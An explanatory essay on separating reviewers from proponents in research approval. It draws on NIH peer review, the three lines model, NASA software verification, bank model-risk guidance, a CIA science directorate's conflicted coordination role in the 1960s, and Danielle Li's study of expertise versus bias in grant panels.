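# Separating reviewers from proponents in the internal approval of research

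## What does it mean to separate reviewers from proponents?

Separating reviewers from proponents means that the people who want a research project to go ahead are not the people who assess it for approval. Government agencies, grant funders, banks, and companies that build advanced AI all do this in some form, though to very different degrees.

Suppose the head of a laboratory office in a government agency has $10 million for the coming year and twelve proposals that would together cost $25 million. Three of the twelve come from his own office. He reads and ranks them all, then sends the ranking to the agency's director, who usually signs it. He will probably rank his own office's proposals high in good faith, since he knows that work best and chose its direction because he thought it the most promising. A colleague whose proposal came ninth cannot tell whether the ranking reflects the quality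 of the proposals or who wrote them, and quite possibly the laboratory head cannot tell either.

### Four roles

A *proponent* is a person or office that proposes a project or gains if it goes ahead. A *reviewer* assesses the proposal and reports findings or makes a recommendation, and may or may not have the power to stop the project. The *decision-maker* gives final approval after the review. A *coordinator* is an office whose job is to fit several offices' research into one programme and budget.

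The laboratory head is a proponent of three projects and the reviewer of twelve. Because the director usually signs whatever arrives, the laboratory head is close to being the decision-maker as well. If the agency also asks him to remove duplication between offices, he becomes a coordinator, and a coordinator who finds that two projects overlap usually gets a say in which one continues. The CIA had a dispute over this sort of arrangement when one of its directorates judged research that it also competed to do.

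The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, gives these roles to different people. Scientists apply for grants. As the blood-banking association AABB described the process in *NIH to Begin Centralized Peer Review for Grant Applications* (2025), panels called study sections score each application's scientific merit, advisory councils then consider whether it fits the mission, and the directors of NIH's institutes decide what to fund.

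### Merit review and safety review

Merit reviewers judge whether a project is worth its cost compared with others, and safety reviewers judge whether its possible harms are low enough for it to proceed. A biased merit reviewer takes money from his rivals, but bias in safety review can endanger people outside the laboratory. For example, if a laboratory head's favourite project involves a toxic gas in a building next to a housing estate, and he also judges whether the ventilation is good enough, his bias could put the neighbours at risk.

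Merit review ranks projects against each other, so when one moves up, another moves down, and the person who proposed the lower-ranked project has both a reason to object and the expertise to do it well. Safety review creates no such loser inside the organisation. If the laboratory head approves his own gas experiment, no colleague loses funding, and the people on the estate may never hear of it. Safety mistakes can also be permanent, as when someone is poisoned, whereas a bad funding decision wastes a year's money and can be corrected in the next round.

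Separation also has different drawbacks in grant review and safety review. The best judges of a research proposal tend to work in the same field, so many of them have something to gain or lose, and an agency that excludes them all gives up much of its expertise. In safety review, the worry is more that a reviewer with no stake in the project loses nothing by refusing it, and so may refuse too often. An organisation might sensibly tolerate some favouritism in awarding grants and still want outsiders to review safety.

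### Degrees of separation

The mildest measure is disclosure. The laboratory head tells the director which proposals are his, and the director can then discount the ranking. But the head still has an interest in the outcome, and the director has to guess how large the discount should be. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) goes a little further in its position paper *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, where it expects auditors to report any impairment of their independence to the board and put safeguards in place.

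Recusal means that a reviewer with a conflict of interest stands aside from one decision but remains a reviewer. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) applies a version of it to auditors, who should decline to vouch for any activity that they run or have recently run. Recusal works well when decisions are independent of each other, but badly when proposals are ranked for a share of a fixed budget. A laboratory head who leaves the room while others discuss his three proposals still scores the nine that compete with them. If the remaining reviewers work for him, they may also favor his proposals because they know whose they are.

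The remaining measures are forms of structural separation, which places reviewers and proponents in different offices, under different superiors, on different budgets or with different employers.

Reviewers in a *separate office* have no projects of their own and so no direct stake, but both offices may still answer to a research chief whose reputation depends on the programme. In 2025, NIH moved the review branches of 23 funding institutes into its Center for Scientific Review, which already handled most applications. NIH said this would reduce bias by "entirely separating the peer review and funding components", according to Axios' *NIH moves to centralize peer review operations for grants and research* (2025), though an employee told the outlet that strict policies against bias already existed. The reform separates reviewers from funders rather than from applicants. Reed (2026), the acting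 director of the office that took over the work, attributes most of the efficiencies since then to economies of scale in *One Year Later*, noting that the institutes had reviewed about 23% of applications with about half of the review staff. His figures support the claim that one office can review more cheaply, but he doesn't compare bias before and after the move, so it is still unclear whether the office's judgments are fairer.

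A *separate superior* protects a reviewer from the simplest pressure, an order or a bad appraisal from the person whose project is under review. The project can still put pressure on the reviewer through funding. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Space Shuttle programme, but the programme provided part of the office's money for software review. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) therefore classed the office as independent in management but not in finances.

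With a *separate budget*, a programme that runs short of cash can no longer take the reviewers' funds. But the reviewers still work in the same organisation as the proponents, so they share its habits and may want a job on the proponents' side in a few years.

A *separate employer* removes that career interest as well, at least in principle, but working for another organisation is not enough to make a reviewer independent. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, an "independent external" party has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. Even an independent reviewer may know too little about the work. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, points out that outside auditors may lack context, that companies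 may not want to show them sensitive work, and that an audit usually captures a single moment.

These steps do not always come in order, as the National Research Council's committee found when it looked at who checks critical software. It split independence into three parts. *Technical* independence means that the reviewers did not help to build the system and form their own understanding of it. *Managerial* independence means that they sit outside the organisation that builds it, and choose for themselves what to examine, by what methods, and which problems to pursue. *Financial* independence means that somebody outside the development effort controls their budget. The committee then described four arrangements in common use:

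| Arrangement | Where the reviewers sit | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | Developer's company, same managers as the developers | None | None | None |
| Internal | Developer's company, different managers | Some | Some | None |
| Modified | Another company, but with direction and money from the same office as the developers | Some | Some | None |
| Classical | Outside the developer's organisation, reporting to a part of the customer with no role in development | Full | Full | Full |

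On this account, having a different employer adds little to reviewers' independence if the same office directs and pays both sides, and reviewers can be independent even when they share an employer with the proponents. On its Trident submarine programme, the US Navy had one naval laboratory write software and another check it, and the committee classed this as full independence although both laboratories belonged to the Navy.

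The Air Force told the committee that the farther its reviewers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. It also said that independent reviewers had caught errors everyone else would have missed, and that having a capable review team made developers more careful. These were the agency's impressions of its own practice, not measurements, though in reporting the delays it was acknowledging a drawback of something it favoured.

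### What a reviewer needs besides distance

A perfectly independent reviewer can still be useless. He also needs information, competence, time, and the power to delay or stop the project.

Proponents nearly always know more about a project than anyone who checks it, so a reviewer who sees only the file that the project team prepared is reviewing the team's account of the project rather than the project itself. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that organisations that assess their own AI systems have better access to the relevant material but may also be more forgiving. Giving reviewers access to the proponents' tests does not fully solve the problem. The National Research Council's committee wanted reviewers to have their own testing tools, or at least to check the ones they shared with proponents, because a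 faulty tool can cause both teams to miss the same error.

Requiring reviewers to be competent makes it harder to keep them separate from proponents. The committee asked for reviewers who already knew the system or had the engineering background to learn it quickly, and they are easiest to find among the people who build such systems. It considered the supply of familiar staff the main benefit of keeping review inside the company, but warned that staff who share a workplace with the developers may also share their blind spots.

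In the committee's view, late and extensive changes to a system call for more review, but tight deadlines and budgets push managers to order less. US bank regulators make some allowance for time pressure. Banks use statistical models to estimate such things as losses, and normally have somebody test a model before its first use. Under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies, an urgent business need can justify using a model before that testing is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring in the meantime.

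Reviewers' power also matters, because a reviewer who can only write a memo depends on whoever reads it to act. The committee recommended that findings go to the developers and the managers above them at the same time, which gives the developers no chance to soften the findings before managers see them. NTIA would have auditors check that a company's internal review involves a "sufficiently empowered decisionmaker" who had no direct part in developing or operating the system. The power to delay a project may be almost as useful as a veto when the project has a launch date.

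Bank regulators seem to have changed their view of how much structure matters next to these four. In its 2011 *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve held that effective challenge of a model depends on "incentives, competence, and influence", and it went into detail about separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. The 2026 revision drops that detail. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, calls this a notable shift. The regulators now write that the quality of testing depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure".

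The agencies' revised text still asks for reviewers who are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing to get changes made. The agencies base the revision on supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling, and they cite no study of banks that organised review in different ways. They are surely right that a well-placed reviewer who does not look hard will find nothing. But how hard a reviewer looks depends partly on who sets their bonus, so the rigour of a review is hard to separate from how the bank organises it.

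### The three lines model

Many companies divide responsibility for risk using the Institute of Internal Auditors' "three lines" model. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks. The second line is specialists who oversee those risks, advise on them and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the organisation's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. In a company laboratory that works with toxic gas, for example, the laboratory manager runs the experiments and maintains the valves. The safety officer sets exposure limits, inspects the laboratory every month and challenges the manager about risky tests. Once a year, an internal auditor checks the inspection records. If the safety officer skipped four of the twelve inspections, the auditor tells the board.

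The model separates people less than its name suggests. The IIA lets one person both run an activity and oversee its risks, and it describes the second line as "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. Only internal audit must be independent of management. In the example, the auditor judges whether the inspections happened, while the safety officer, who is part of management, judges whether next week's gas test should go ahead.

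Schuett, who proposed the model for AI companies, collected the main complaints about it from other industries. The complaints are that risk specialists work close to the people who make the profits and can pick up their appetite for risk, that they often lack the skill to challenge those people, and that they may not realise they see only what those people choose to show them. With several layers of checkers, each can also assume that another has caught the problem. Even so, in a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed the model. Schuett still favoured it, but conceded that he could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence he found concerns only internal audit. In one study of multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units in the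 same company, but the study relied on 37 heads of audit and measured managers' beliefs about risk, not how often things went wrong.

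## What happened when a CIA directorate judged research it also competed to do?

In July 1967 the CIA made the head of its science directorate the coordinator of research across the agency. His own offices competed with other CIA offices to do that research. Officers in one of the competing offices, the Technical Services Division, complained that he was both a contestant and the judge. He did have a conflict of interest, but it is much harder to tell whether he used his position to favour his own offices.

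The fullest account is the CIA's *The Directorate of Science and Technology 1962-1970* (1972), a top-secret internal history that the agency released in 2003 with many deletions. The science directorate produced it, so it is one party's account of the dispute, though its historian was frank about several embarrassing things. The CIA has also released some of the memos officials wrote during the dispute.

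### The rivals

At the start of the 1960s the CIA had three directorates. One ran spies and secret operations, one analysed intelligence, and one provided support such as communications and supplies. Each did some scientific work. John McCone, who became the agency's director in November 1961, wanted to bring all the scientific work together. In February 1962 he created a research directorate under Herbert Scoville, who had been the head of scientific intelligence.

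The Technical Services Division belonged to the clandestine directorate. According to CIA's *Research and Development*, a budget text of September 1965, it developed equipment and materials for secret operations, including small listening devices. Scoville wanted all of the division's research. Richard Helms, who ran the directorate, would give up only the work that did not directly support his operations, and Scoville dismissed what Helms offered as "cats and dogs". An internal CIA report on the reorganisation gave two reasons for leaving the division where it was: its engineers needed close relations with the people who used their equipment, and Scoville already had plenty to do.

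Richard Bissell, who had run the U-2 spy plane project, argued for close relations between developers and users in the agency's aircraft work. If one directorate designed a cargo parachute and another dropped the cargo, the designer and the man in the field, who might have his own ideas about the design, would answer to different bosses. Bissell had found that development went faster and met users' needs better when both worked for the same manager. The CIA therefore had a respectable reason to leave research scattered among its directorates, but somebody then had to prevent that research from overlapping.

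Scoville had to build his new Office of Research and Development from nothing, and at the end of 1962 he received a few Technical Services projects of general use to the agency. According to the CIA budget text, the research office did basic and applied research, while Technical Services did development and engineering. When Technical Services needed research, it asked the science directorate to do it and then monitored the progress, which made it a customer of the research office. By 1967 the two offices were also rivals, because both worked on eavesdropping equipment and they could not agree on how to divide the work.

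### The review board of 1963

In April 1963 the CIA set up a Research and Development Review Board to review the agency's research as a whole and coordinate its parts. General Marshall Carter, the agency's second-in-command, chaired it. The members included the head of the research directorate, the chief of Technical Services, and the heads of communications, scientific intelligence and photographic interpretation. Nearly all the members were proponents, but Carter outranked them and had no laboratory of his own to protect.

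Carter held the chair for less than four months. Scoville had already handed in his resignation, complaining that the agency had adopted almost none of his recommendations. McCone wanted to replace Scoville with Albert Wheelon, a 34-year-old physicist who had taken over scientific intelligence, and asked him how to organise the work.

In July 1963, Wheelon described two options. McCone could abolish the research directorate, hand its offices to other parts of the agency, and create a small staff under the director to review every research programme and budget. These reviewers would have had no projects of their own. Or he could strengthen the directorate, give it authority over all research, and pass all the research money through it to whichever office did the work. Wheelon wrote that he understood McCone to oppose the first option, and listed what he would need if he took over a stronger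 directorate.

So the man who presented the choice was also the leading candidate to run the larger of the two organisations. This probably made little difference, because McCone had wanted a big scientific directorate from the start and the president's intelligence advisers were pressing him for one. In August the agency enlarged the directorate, renamed it the Directorate of Science and Technology, and put Wheelon in charge. It also made him chairman of the review board, replacing Carter.

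Everyone involved must have known the objection to this sort of arrangement, because Ray Cline, the head of the analysis directorate, was loudly making it about a different matter. He opposed the reorganisation's transfer of the Office of Scientific Intelligence, which assessed foreign science and weapons, from him to Wheelon. Cline reminded Carter of the charge that the agency's operations people had evaluated their own work in the Bay of Pigs affair. He argued that if Wheelon's directorate both collected technical intelligence and judged what it meant, its judgments would be suspect as well. Wheelon thought that analysts and engineers would learn from each other. Cline had a stake too, because he was losing an office. When inspectors visited the office in 1964, almost all the professionals who volunteered an opinion thought they could do better work back under the analysis directorate.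 The inspectors thought it was too early to tell whether this was true.

Technical Services had once had an advantage of its own, because it ran an earlier Research Board that met twice a year to hear about research problems. According to a CIA memo on the board's membership, the board as a result knew more about the problems of the clandestine service than about those of the agency as a whole. This could happen without anyone cheating, since board members learned about the problems their hosts chose to brief them on.

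The chairmanship gave Wheelon little power. The agency's executive director had led him to believe that he would coordinate all of its research, but the other directorates kept control of theirs, and nobody ordered them to give it up. The CIA historian described the board as "an arbiter of ad hoc compromises". Two years later each office still drew up its own research programme, and the board only asked about their problems.

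Carter also tried to keep approval of individual projects at his own level. CIA's *Approval Points and Procedures for DD/S&T Activities*, a November 1963 memo, describes draft rules that the Comptroller's office had prepared on his instructions, which would require his approval for research projects from every directorate. Wheelon's conflict of interest could not do much damage while he could only broker deals and other people approved the projects. But this arrangement also meant that nobody was really coordinating the agency's research.

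### Fourteen drafts

By 1965 the lack of coordination was causing trouble. The CIA's inspector general reported serious technical problems at the photographic interpretation centre and found that it coordinated poorly with the agency's other technical offices. The director agreed to consider a charter that would give Wheelon authority over all technical work. Officials wrote about fourteen versions of it between September 1965 and March 1966.

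Every version made one person responsible. The officials disagreed mainly about details, such as where in the agency to put the assistant handling day-to-day coordination. The placement mattered because an assistant on Wheelon's staff would depend on Wheelon for promotion. Some of them also doubted whether Wheelon could advise the director objectively on everyone's research "while his own Offices pushed claims in competition with the other technical components".

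In CIA's *Comments on Draft of Notice* (1966), Wheelon accepted the current draft except for a requirement that he send the agency's research plan, and any disputed projects, to the director through the Office of Planning, Programming and Budgeting. He thought this step added very little and might burden the process. He wrote that the budget office would support the director as usual anyway, and offered to reconsider if there were important reasons for the rule.

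Suppose that Technical Services and the research office both want to build a new transmitter, and the coordinator recommends his own office. If the dispute goes through the budget office, someone who has no laboratory reads both cases before the director does. Otherwise, the director may hear about the dispute mainly from one of the parties. Wheelon may have objected only to the paperwork, as he said, but he was asking to drop the only step that guaranteed that an office without a stake would see the disagreements.

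The head of the budget office replied within days. He wanted the coordinator to rank the parts of the research plan and offer alternatives, explain the long-range commitments behind each proposal, and set milestones at which the agency could cut off a project's funding. The directorates would keep responsibility for their own research, his office would review the agency's plan, and the director would approve it. He described the coordinator's role as "advisory", with all authority coming from the director, the deputy director and the executive director. The coordinator would therefore have reviewed research without deciding on it, and the director could have considered the alternatives if he distrusted the coordinator's ranking.

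The more obvious solution was to appoint a technical director who stood above all the offices and had no projects. The CIA historian reported that nobody seriously considered it, because the officials wanted a structure that would work and that every directorate would accept. This is easy to believe, because over the previous four years the clandestine directorate had fought hard to avoid losing even part of Technical Services. A technical director with real authority would have threatened its control of the rest, as well as Wheelon's position. The directorates may have preferred a coordinator they could resist to a neutral one they would have to obey, although that is a guess about their motives.

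Wheelon and his office directors had also decided against a smaller version of the idea. Since 1963 a board of outside scientists under August Kinzel, a vice president of the chemical company Union Carbide, had advised the director on all the agency's science. Wheelon thought most of its members were too specialised for that. In July 1965 he and his office directors agreed to rely on expert panels of equal standing, with no senior board and no single scientific adviser to the director, and the agency let the Kinzel board lapse. It set up a senior panel of outsiders in November 1967, after Wheelon had left, and the science directorate drafted the invitations for the director to sign. The panel could give the director an independent opinion, but he still relied on the directorate to organise it.

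### The notice of July 1967

The charter then remained untouched for more than a year. Helms became director of the CIA. Wheelon left in 1966, and Carl Duckett, an engineer who had run the directorate's missile analysis centre, replaced him.

The issue came up again in the spring of 1967, when the budget office tried to draw up a single research programme for audio operations (bugging) and the research office and Technical Services could not agree on their shares. Sidney Gottlieb, the chief of Technical Services, called a series of meetings to resolve the dispute. CIA's *Notes from Meeting of 25 May* (1967) lists some of the questions raised, including how the research office "got into 'competition'" with Technical Services over hardware, and whether formally dividing the work would gradually lead to a single research organisation for the whole agency.

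Less than two weeks later, the CIA had a draft agreement, *Research and Development Support for the Clandestine Services* (1967). The research office would do applied research for all directorates, and Technical Services would concentrate on development and engineering. Each year Technical Services would ask the clandestine service what it needed, keep the development work, and submit the research questions to the research office "for consideration". The two would combine their programmes before the budget season began. This gave them less to fight over but made Technical Services depend on its rival for research.

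The agency published the coordination notice on 17 July 1967. It made Duckett responsible to the director for coordinating all research, development and engineering, and let him appoint a special assistant. The offices would plan together and then carry out their own projects while Duckett monitored them. He had to call the heads of all the directorates together at least once a year. The head of the clandestine directorate, who oversaw Technical Services, had endorsed the plan jointly with Duckett.

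His subordinates were less happy. In December 1970 the deputy chief of Technical Services told the CIA historian that Duckett acted as "both protagonist and judge, or decision-maker" in the meetings that reviewed projects for approval. The notice made Duckett a staff officer who answered to the director, and the budget office had called the role advisory a year earlier. If the complaint was accurate, people at those meetings experienced the role as more than advisory.

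Technical Services also complained that the research office gave it less than wholehearted support on broad research, which Technical Services had neither the authority nor the money to do itself. This may have mattered more than what happened in the meetings. For example, if Technical Services had needed a longer-lasting battery for a listening device and the research office had put the request near the bottom of its list, nobody would have rejected the project, so there would have been no decision to appeal.

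The science directorate had itself been the weaker side in a dispute over funding. Spy planes and satellites came under the National Reconnaissance Program, which the CIA shared with the Pentagon. Wheelon had to ask the programme's director for money to run projects that the CIA had previously budgeted for itself. He argued several times for CIA control of those funds, without success. The CIA historian traced much of the bad feeling between the two organisations to this dispute.

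In September 1970 Duckett proposed to make the coordination more formal. A new board would have two members from each directorate, two from the budget office, and one from the Office of Special Projects, which ran satellite work within his own directorate. Three of the eleven members would therefore be his, and his special assistant would be the chairman. The board would prepare a research plan and cost estimates for the whole agency, look for gaps, guard against wasteful duplication, and submit the results to Duckett. In April 1963 the chairman had been the deputy director of the CIA, but now it would be an aide to one of the competitors. Still, the other directorates would have had six seats, enough to outvote him, and the budget office would also have been represented.

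Duckett understood why the head of a directorate might stay out of a board's discussions. Wheelon had chaired the board that recommended promotions in the directorate, and Duckett thought Wheelon tended to "steer the vote". When Duckett took over, he made one of his office directors the chair and stopped attending, so that he could act on the board's advice without having shaped it. But the candidates for promotion all worked for him, whereas the research board would have compared his own offices with other people's. Staying out of its discussions would not have removed his interest in the result.

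According to the history, the new board was already at work in 1970, but CIA's *Agenda* (1972), dated March 1972, is for a "1st meeting". The organisers planned to give members a paragraph on "previous schisms" between the offices. They also wanted each research office to have one member on a standing technical committee, and suggested that if "politics" required planning officers to attend, they should come as observers.

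### What the arrangement achieved

At the end of 1968 Duckett's special assistant reported that planning had improved and that the heads of the other directorates were helping to steer the research programme. He also reported better contracting and a computer system that tracked research contracts across the agency's technical offices. These gains are plausible, since before 1967 nobody had been able to make the offices plan together. But the special assistant did the coordinating himself, so he was reporting on his own work.

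The best example of the two offices helping each other is Gottlieb's request that the research office repeat some of Technical Services' exploratory work on secret writing. A second look by a separate team led to a system that worked well enough for operations. The CIA historian used the case to argue that some duplication is wise. Research is uncertain, and researchers struggle to stay unbiased about their own ideas, so a second team may see what the first one missed.

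Having two research offices was therefore useful in itself, and a single neutral laboratory might not have produced the same result. The secret-writing case does less to vindicate the coordinator, because the chief of Technical Services requested the second look himself. Part of the coordinator's job was to tell useful duplication from wasteful duplication. An interest can easily affect that judgment, because when two offices work on the same problem, each is likely to think the other is the duplicate.

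Officials outside the science directorate also checked its spending. Duckett explained the rules in October 1968, after the inspector general had started asking about two of the directorate's contractors. His office directors could approve small contracts themselves. He had to approve anything above $25,000 for research and analysis, or above $50,000 for research and development. Contracts above $150,000 also needed the approval of the agency's executive director, after the budget office had reviewed them. If the money came from the CIA's own budget, a Contract Review Board outside the science directorate also had to agree.

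These were real limits on what Duckett could do alone, and the officials who enforced them did not depend on him for their jobs, except for his special assistant for coordination, who represented the directorate on the Contract Review Board. But by the time a $200,000 contract reached the board, the agency had already decided which office would do the work, and the board had little reason to ask whether a rival's proposal had been better. A series of contracts for $140,000 each would not have reached the board.

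### Did he favour his own offices?

The evidence that Duckett did this is thin. The historian attributed the complaint to a single conversation with the deputy chief of the rival office, and gave no example of a good project that Duckett had turned down. But the historian was writing for the directorate, with Duckett's name on the title page, and had no obvious reason to invent an accusation against its head. The favourable account of the coordination, which got more space, came from conversations with Duckett's special assistant.

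The history includes a table comparing the directorate's research spending with the agency's total for each year from 1963 to 1970, but the CIA deleted the numbers before releasing it. Even the complete table would be only weak evidence of whether Duckett favored his own directorate. A jump in the directorate's share after July 1967 would look suspicious, but it could also have happened because the directorate was young and the director wanted it to grow. If the share stayed flat, Duckett could still have protected weak projects of his own while better ones elsewhere went without money. A list of all the proposals, with the office behind each and the decision on it, would be much more useful.

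Some doubtful research appears to have survived. The historian described a computer research centre in Duckett's research office as a "hotly debated" and questionable way to improve the agency's use of computers, and suggested that one purpose might be to keep valued employees who would otherwise resign. According to the 1972 CIA agenda, the agency had spent money since the 1966 budget year on a field of research whose name the censors removed, had "no successful operations" to show for it, and had budgeted more money for it. Neither case proves favouritism, since funders without a conflict of interest also back failures, and the released agenda doesn't identify the office responsible. But a reviewer from outside the directorate might well have asked harder questions about the computer centre.

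Duckett's own complaint was that coordination "hangs on the dollar sign". The directorates cared about their shares of the research budget, and he wanted to discuss whether the agency had the right balance between different kinds of research. He would have liked to spend about 80% of the money on systems that met known requirements and 20% on free exploration. He had a reasonable case, since officials in his directorate believed that the agency was doing very little applied research and no real basic research. But the split would also have suited him, because Technical Services had no authority to do broad research and much of the 20% would presumably have gone to his own research office.

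I would not conclude from this that the agency funded the wrong projects.

It is better established that by 1970 people in Technical Services did not trust the process, even though their own superior had agreed to it. The historian thought the agency might again consider putting all research under one directorate. That would have ended the rivalry between directorates, but only by making one person responsible for both sides.

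### Who looked at the risks

All of this was merit review. As the historian described them, the coordinator's duties covered plans, costs, priorities, gaps and duplication, but did not include asking whether a project might hurt somebody.

The CIA handled its spy flights differently. A plane lost over another country could cause an international crisis, and the agency needed approval for these missions from a committee under the National Security Council. This committee, known for part of the 1960s as the 303 Committee, decided whether the CIA's secret activities were acceptable. The head of the science directorate helped the CIA's director present and defend the flights there, and sometimes stood in for him. He also advised the director on whether to approve each month's flight schedule, so he still had two roles inside the agency. But the committee, whose members did not work for him, made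 the final decision.

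## Can a body with its own projects judge rival projects fairly?

A body with its own projects can sometimes judge its rivals' work well. A small bias often changes no decisions, and an insider may know far more than a neutral replacement.

An invented example can compare bias with ignorance. An agency can fund two of four equally costly projects. Two belong to the official who coordinates its research and are worth 9 and 6 on a scale that everyone would accept in hindsight. The other two belong to his rivals and are worth 8 and 7. The best pair is his 9 and their 8, worth 17 in total.

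Suppose the coordinator knows exactly what all four projects are worth but adds 3 points to each of his own two. They score 12 and 9, so he funds both, and the agency gets projects worth a total of 15. If he adds only 1 point to each, his weaker project scores 7 and still loses to the rival project worth 8, so he picks the best pair despite his bias.

Now the agency gives the job to an outsider who favours nobody but knows less. He underrates the 9-point project by 3 points and overrates the 7-point project by 3. He funds both of the rivals' projects, and the agency gets 15 points again.

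| Project | True worth | Coordinator adds 3 | Coordinator adds 1 | Unbiased outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's stronger | 9 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Coordinator's weaker | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Rivals' stronger | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rivals' weaker | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| True worth of the funded pair | 17 | 15 | 17 | 15 |

Separating the roles therefore helps when it removes more bias than knowledge. Here it gains nothing if the coordinator adds 3 points, and it leaves the agency 2 worse off if he adds 1. A mistake matters only if it pushes a project across the funding line, so he can add anything less than 2 points without changing the outcome. Above 2, more bias does no more harm, because he has only two projects to fund. If he had ten weak projects and a bigger budget, the harm would keep growing.

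Marking down the coordinator's projects can backfire if the director misjudges the size of the bias. If the coordinator was honest, taking off 3 points leaves his projects at 6 and 3. The agency then funds the rivals' two projects and gets a total of 15, the same as if it had ignored a large bias.

The outsider's errors have no fixed direction, an advantage the table doesn't show. Several outsiders may therefore cancel out each other's mistakes, whereas the coordinator's deputies probably share his bias. But averaging can't supply information that no panel member has. If the 9 depends on an unpublished result known only to specialists, ten outsiders may all underrate it. The example also assumes that the outsider has no reason to please anyone, which depends partly on who pays him. A field experiment on auditors has tested the effect of who pays.

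Rivals may also see favouritism where there is none. Suppose a reviewer's office and its rivals each have two projects, one worth 10 and one worth 4. The reviewer knows which of his own office's projects is which, but he can't tell the rivals' apart, so he gives each of theirs the average, 7. If a project needs 8 to get money, he funds his own office's better project and neither of the rivals'. He has not inflated his own office's scores, but the rivals will see only that all the money went to his office.

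### How NIH keeps scoring apart from funding

NIH is a good place to test this trade-off because its reviewers are working scientists who know the applicants' fields and often have a stake in them. The economist Danielle Li set out to measure both sides of it. Her final results appear in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017). An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), describes in detail how NIH made its decisions in the period she studied.

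A panel called a study section scored each application for an R01, the standard NIH research grant, and one of NIH's institutes considered it for funding. A typical study section had 15 to 30 regular members, who served four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. It met three times a year and considered 40 to 80 applications at each meeting.

Up to three panel members read each application closely and scored it on importance, originality, approach, the applicant's qualifications and the place where the work would happen. The panel rejected the weakest third to half without discussion. It discussed the rest, and then all the members voted anonymously. NIH averaged the votes and ranked each application against others that the same panel had seen that year.

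Institutes funded applications in order of rank until the money ran out. Li found that they departed from that order in fewer than 4% of cases. A panel member could therefore raise a friend's score but could not award funding, and the institute officials who controlled the money had very little say over the scores of applications they favoured.

This arrangement separated reviewers from decision-makers but not from proponents, since the panel members were active researchers in the same fields, and most biomedical researchers depend on NIH grants to keep their laboratories going. Li quotes a reviewer who specialised in neurotoxicology and may well have believed what he described as his attitude on a panel: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

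The institutes also ran some panels themselves until 2025. In slides for an advisory council, NIH (2026) reported that its central review office had handled 94% of R01 applications. The institutes reviewed all contracts, most training awards and large multi-part grants, and the R01 applications that answered their own calls for research. For those R01s, a single institute picked the topic, organised the review and spent the money. An institute that had announced a major push on kidney disease, for example, might not have wanted its panel to rate every kidney proposal as mediocre.

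### Li's estimates of bias and knowledge

Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the panels that judged them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Scientists tend to cite good work, though, so applicants with close reviewers may simply be better.

Li got around this by using the difference between regular and temporary panel members, who had similar qualifications, though regular members had more influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members, but by different numbers of regular members. For example, one applicant might have been cited by two regular members and another by two temporary members. Any difference in their success should then come from the influence of the members who had cited them. As a check, she also compared the same applicant's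 results at different meetings.

Li also needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. For large NIH grants, panels expected so much preliminary evidence that scientists often applied when the research was nearly finished, then published it whether or not they got the grant. Li matched the titles of applications to the titles and abstracts of papers the same scientist published soon afterwards, and counted the papers' citations. For example, she could match an application about how the parasite *Toxoplasma* enters and leaves cells to a paper about how it gets out. She used only papers that came out too soon for the grant to have funded them.

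In the 2013 draft, each additional regular member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. An applicant with a 20% chance would gain about 0.6 percentage points. The figure probably understates the total effect of having a close reviewer, because it compares close regular members with close temporary members, who may also favour the applicant.

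But the panels also judged these applicants more accurately. The link between quality and success was over 50% stronger for applicants with at least one close regular member than for those with the same number of close reviewers, none of whom were regular members. Close reviewers helped good applicants more than weak ones, which would not happen if they were only doing favours.

Li calculated that if panels had treated applicants close to regular members like applicants who were not, the quality of the research NIH funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the published study's estimate as around 3%. Li wrote in the study's abstract that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, meaning that they are at least as large.

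This result narrowly favours the insiders, but it depends on citations being a good measure of quality. If scientists in a close-knit field cite each other generously, the reviewers' favourites will look better than they are, and the benefit of expertise will be overstated. Li's result also concerns reviewers who liked an applicant's kind of science. A coordinator who would lose staff if a rival won has a much stronger interest, and there is no reason to think his knowledge would compensate for that bias to the same extent.

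Li's theoretical model helps explain how much bias a decision-maker can tolerate. A reviewer sees how good an application is, more clearly if it is in his own area, and then advises a committee. He also benefits privately if the committee funds work in his area. Suppose a grant must be worth at least 7 to be the best use of the money, and applications are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. A reviewer whose private benefit is worth 2 will recommend every application in his area worth more than 5. Those applications are worth 7.5 on average, so the committee should follow his advice even though it knows he is biased.

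If the private benefit rises to 5, he recommends everything above 2, and the average value of his recommendations falls to 6. The committee should then ignore him, and his field gets nothing, even for projects worth 10. With these numbers, his advice becomes useless once the benefit passes 3. So a very biased expert harms his own side if the committee understands how biased he is and is free to ignore him. A director who signs whatever the coordinator sends up does not provide this check.

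Bias can also do harm that Li's comparison of funded projects would miss. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that researchers who expect a panel to be biased against them may put less work into their research and applications. Their weaker applications would then seem to justify low scores. She also told the American Economic Association that students from minorities or rural universities might avoid a field that looked like a club.

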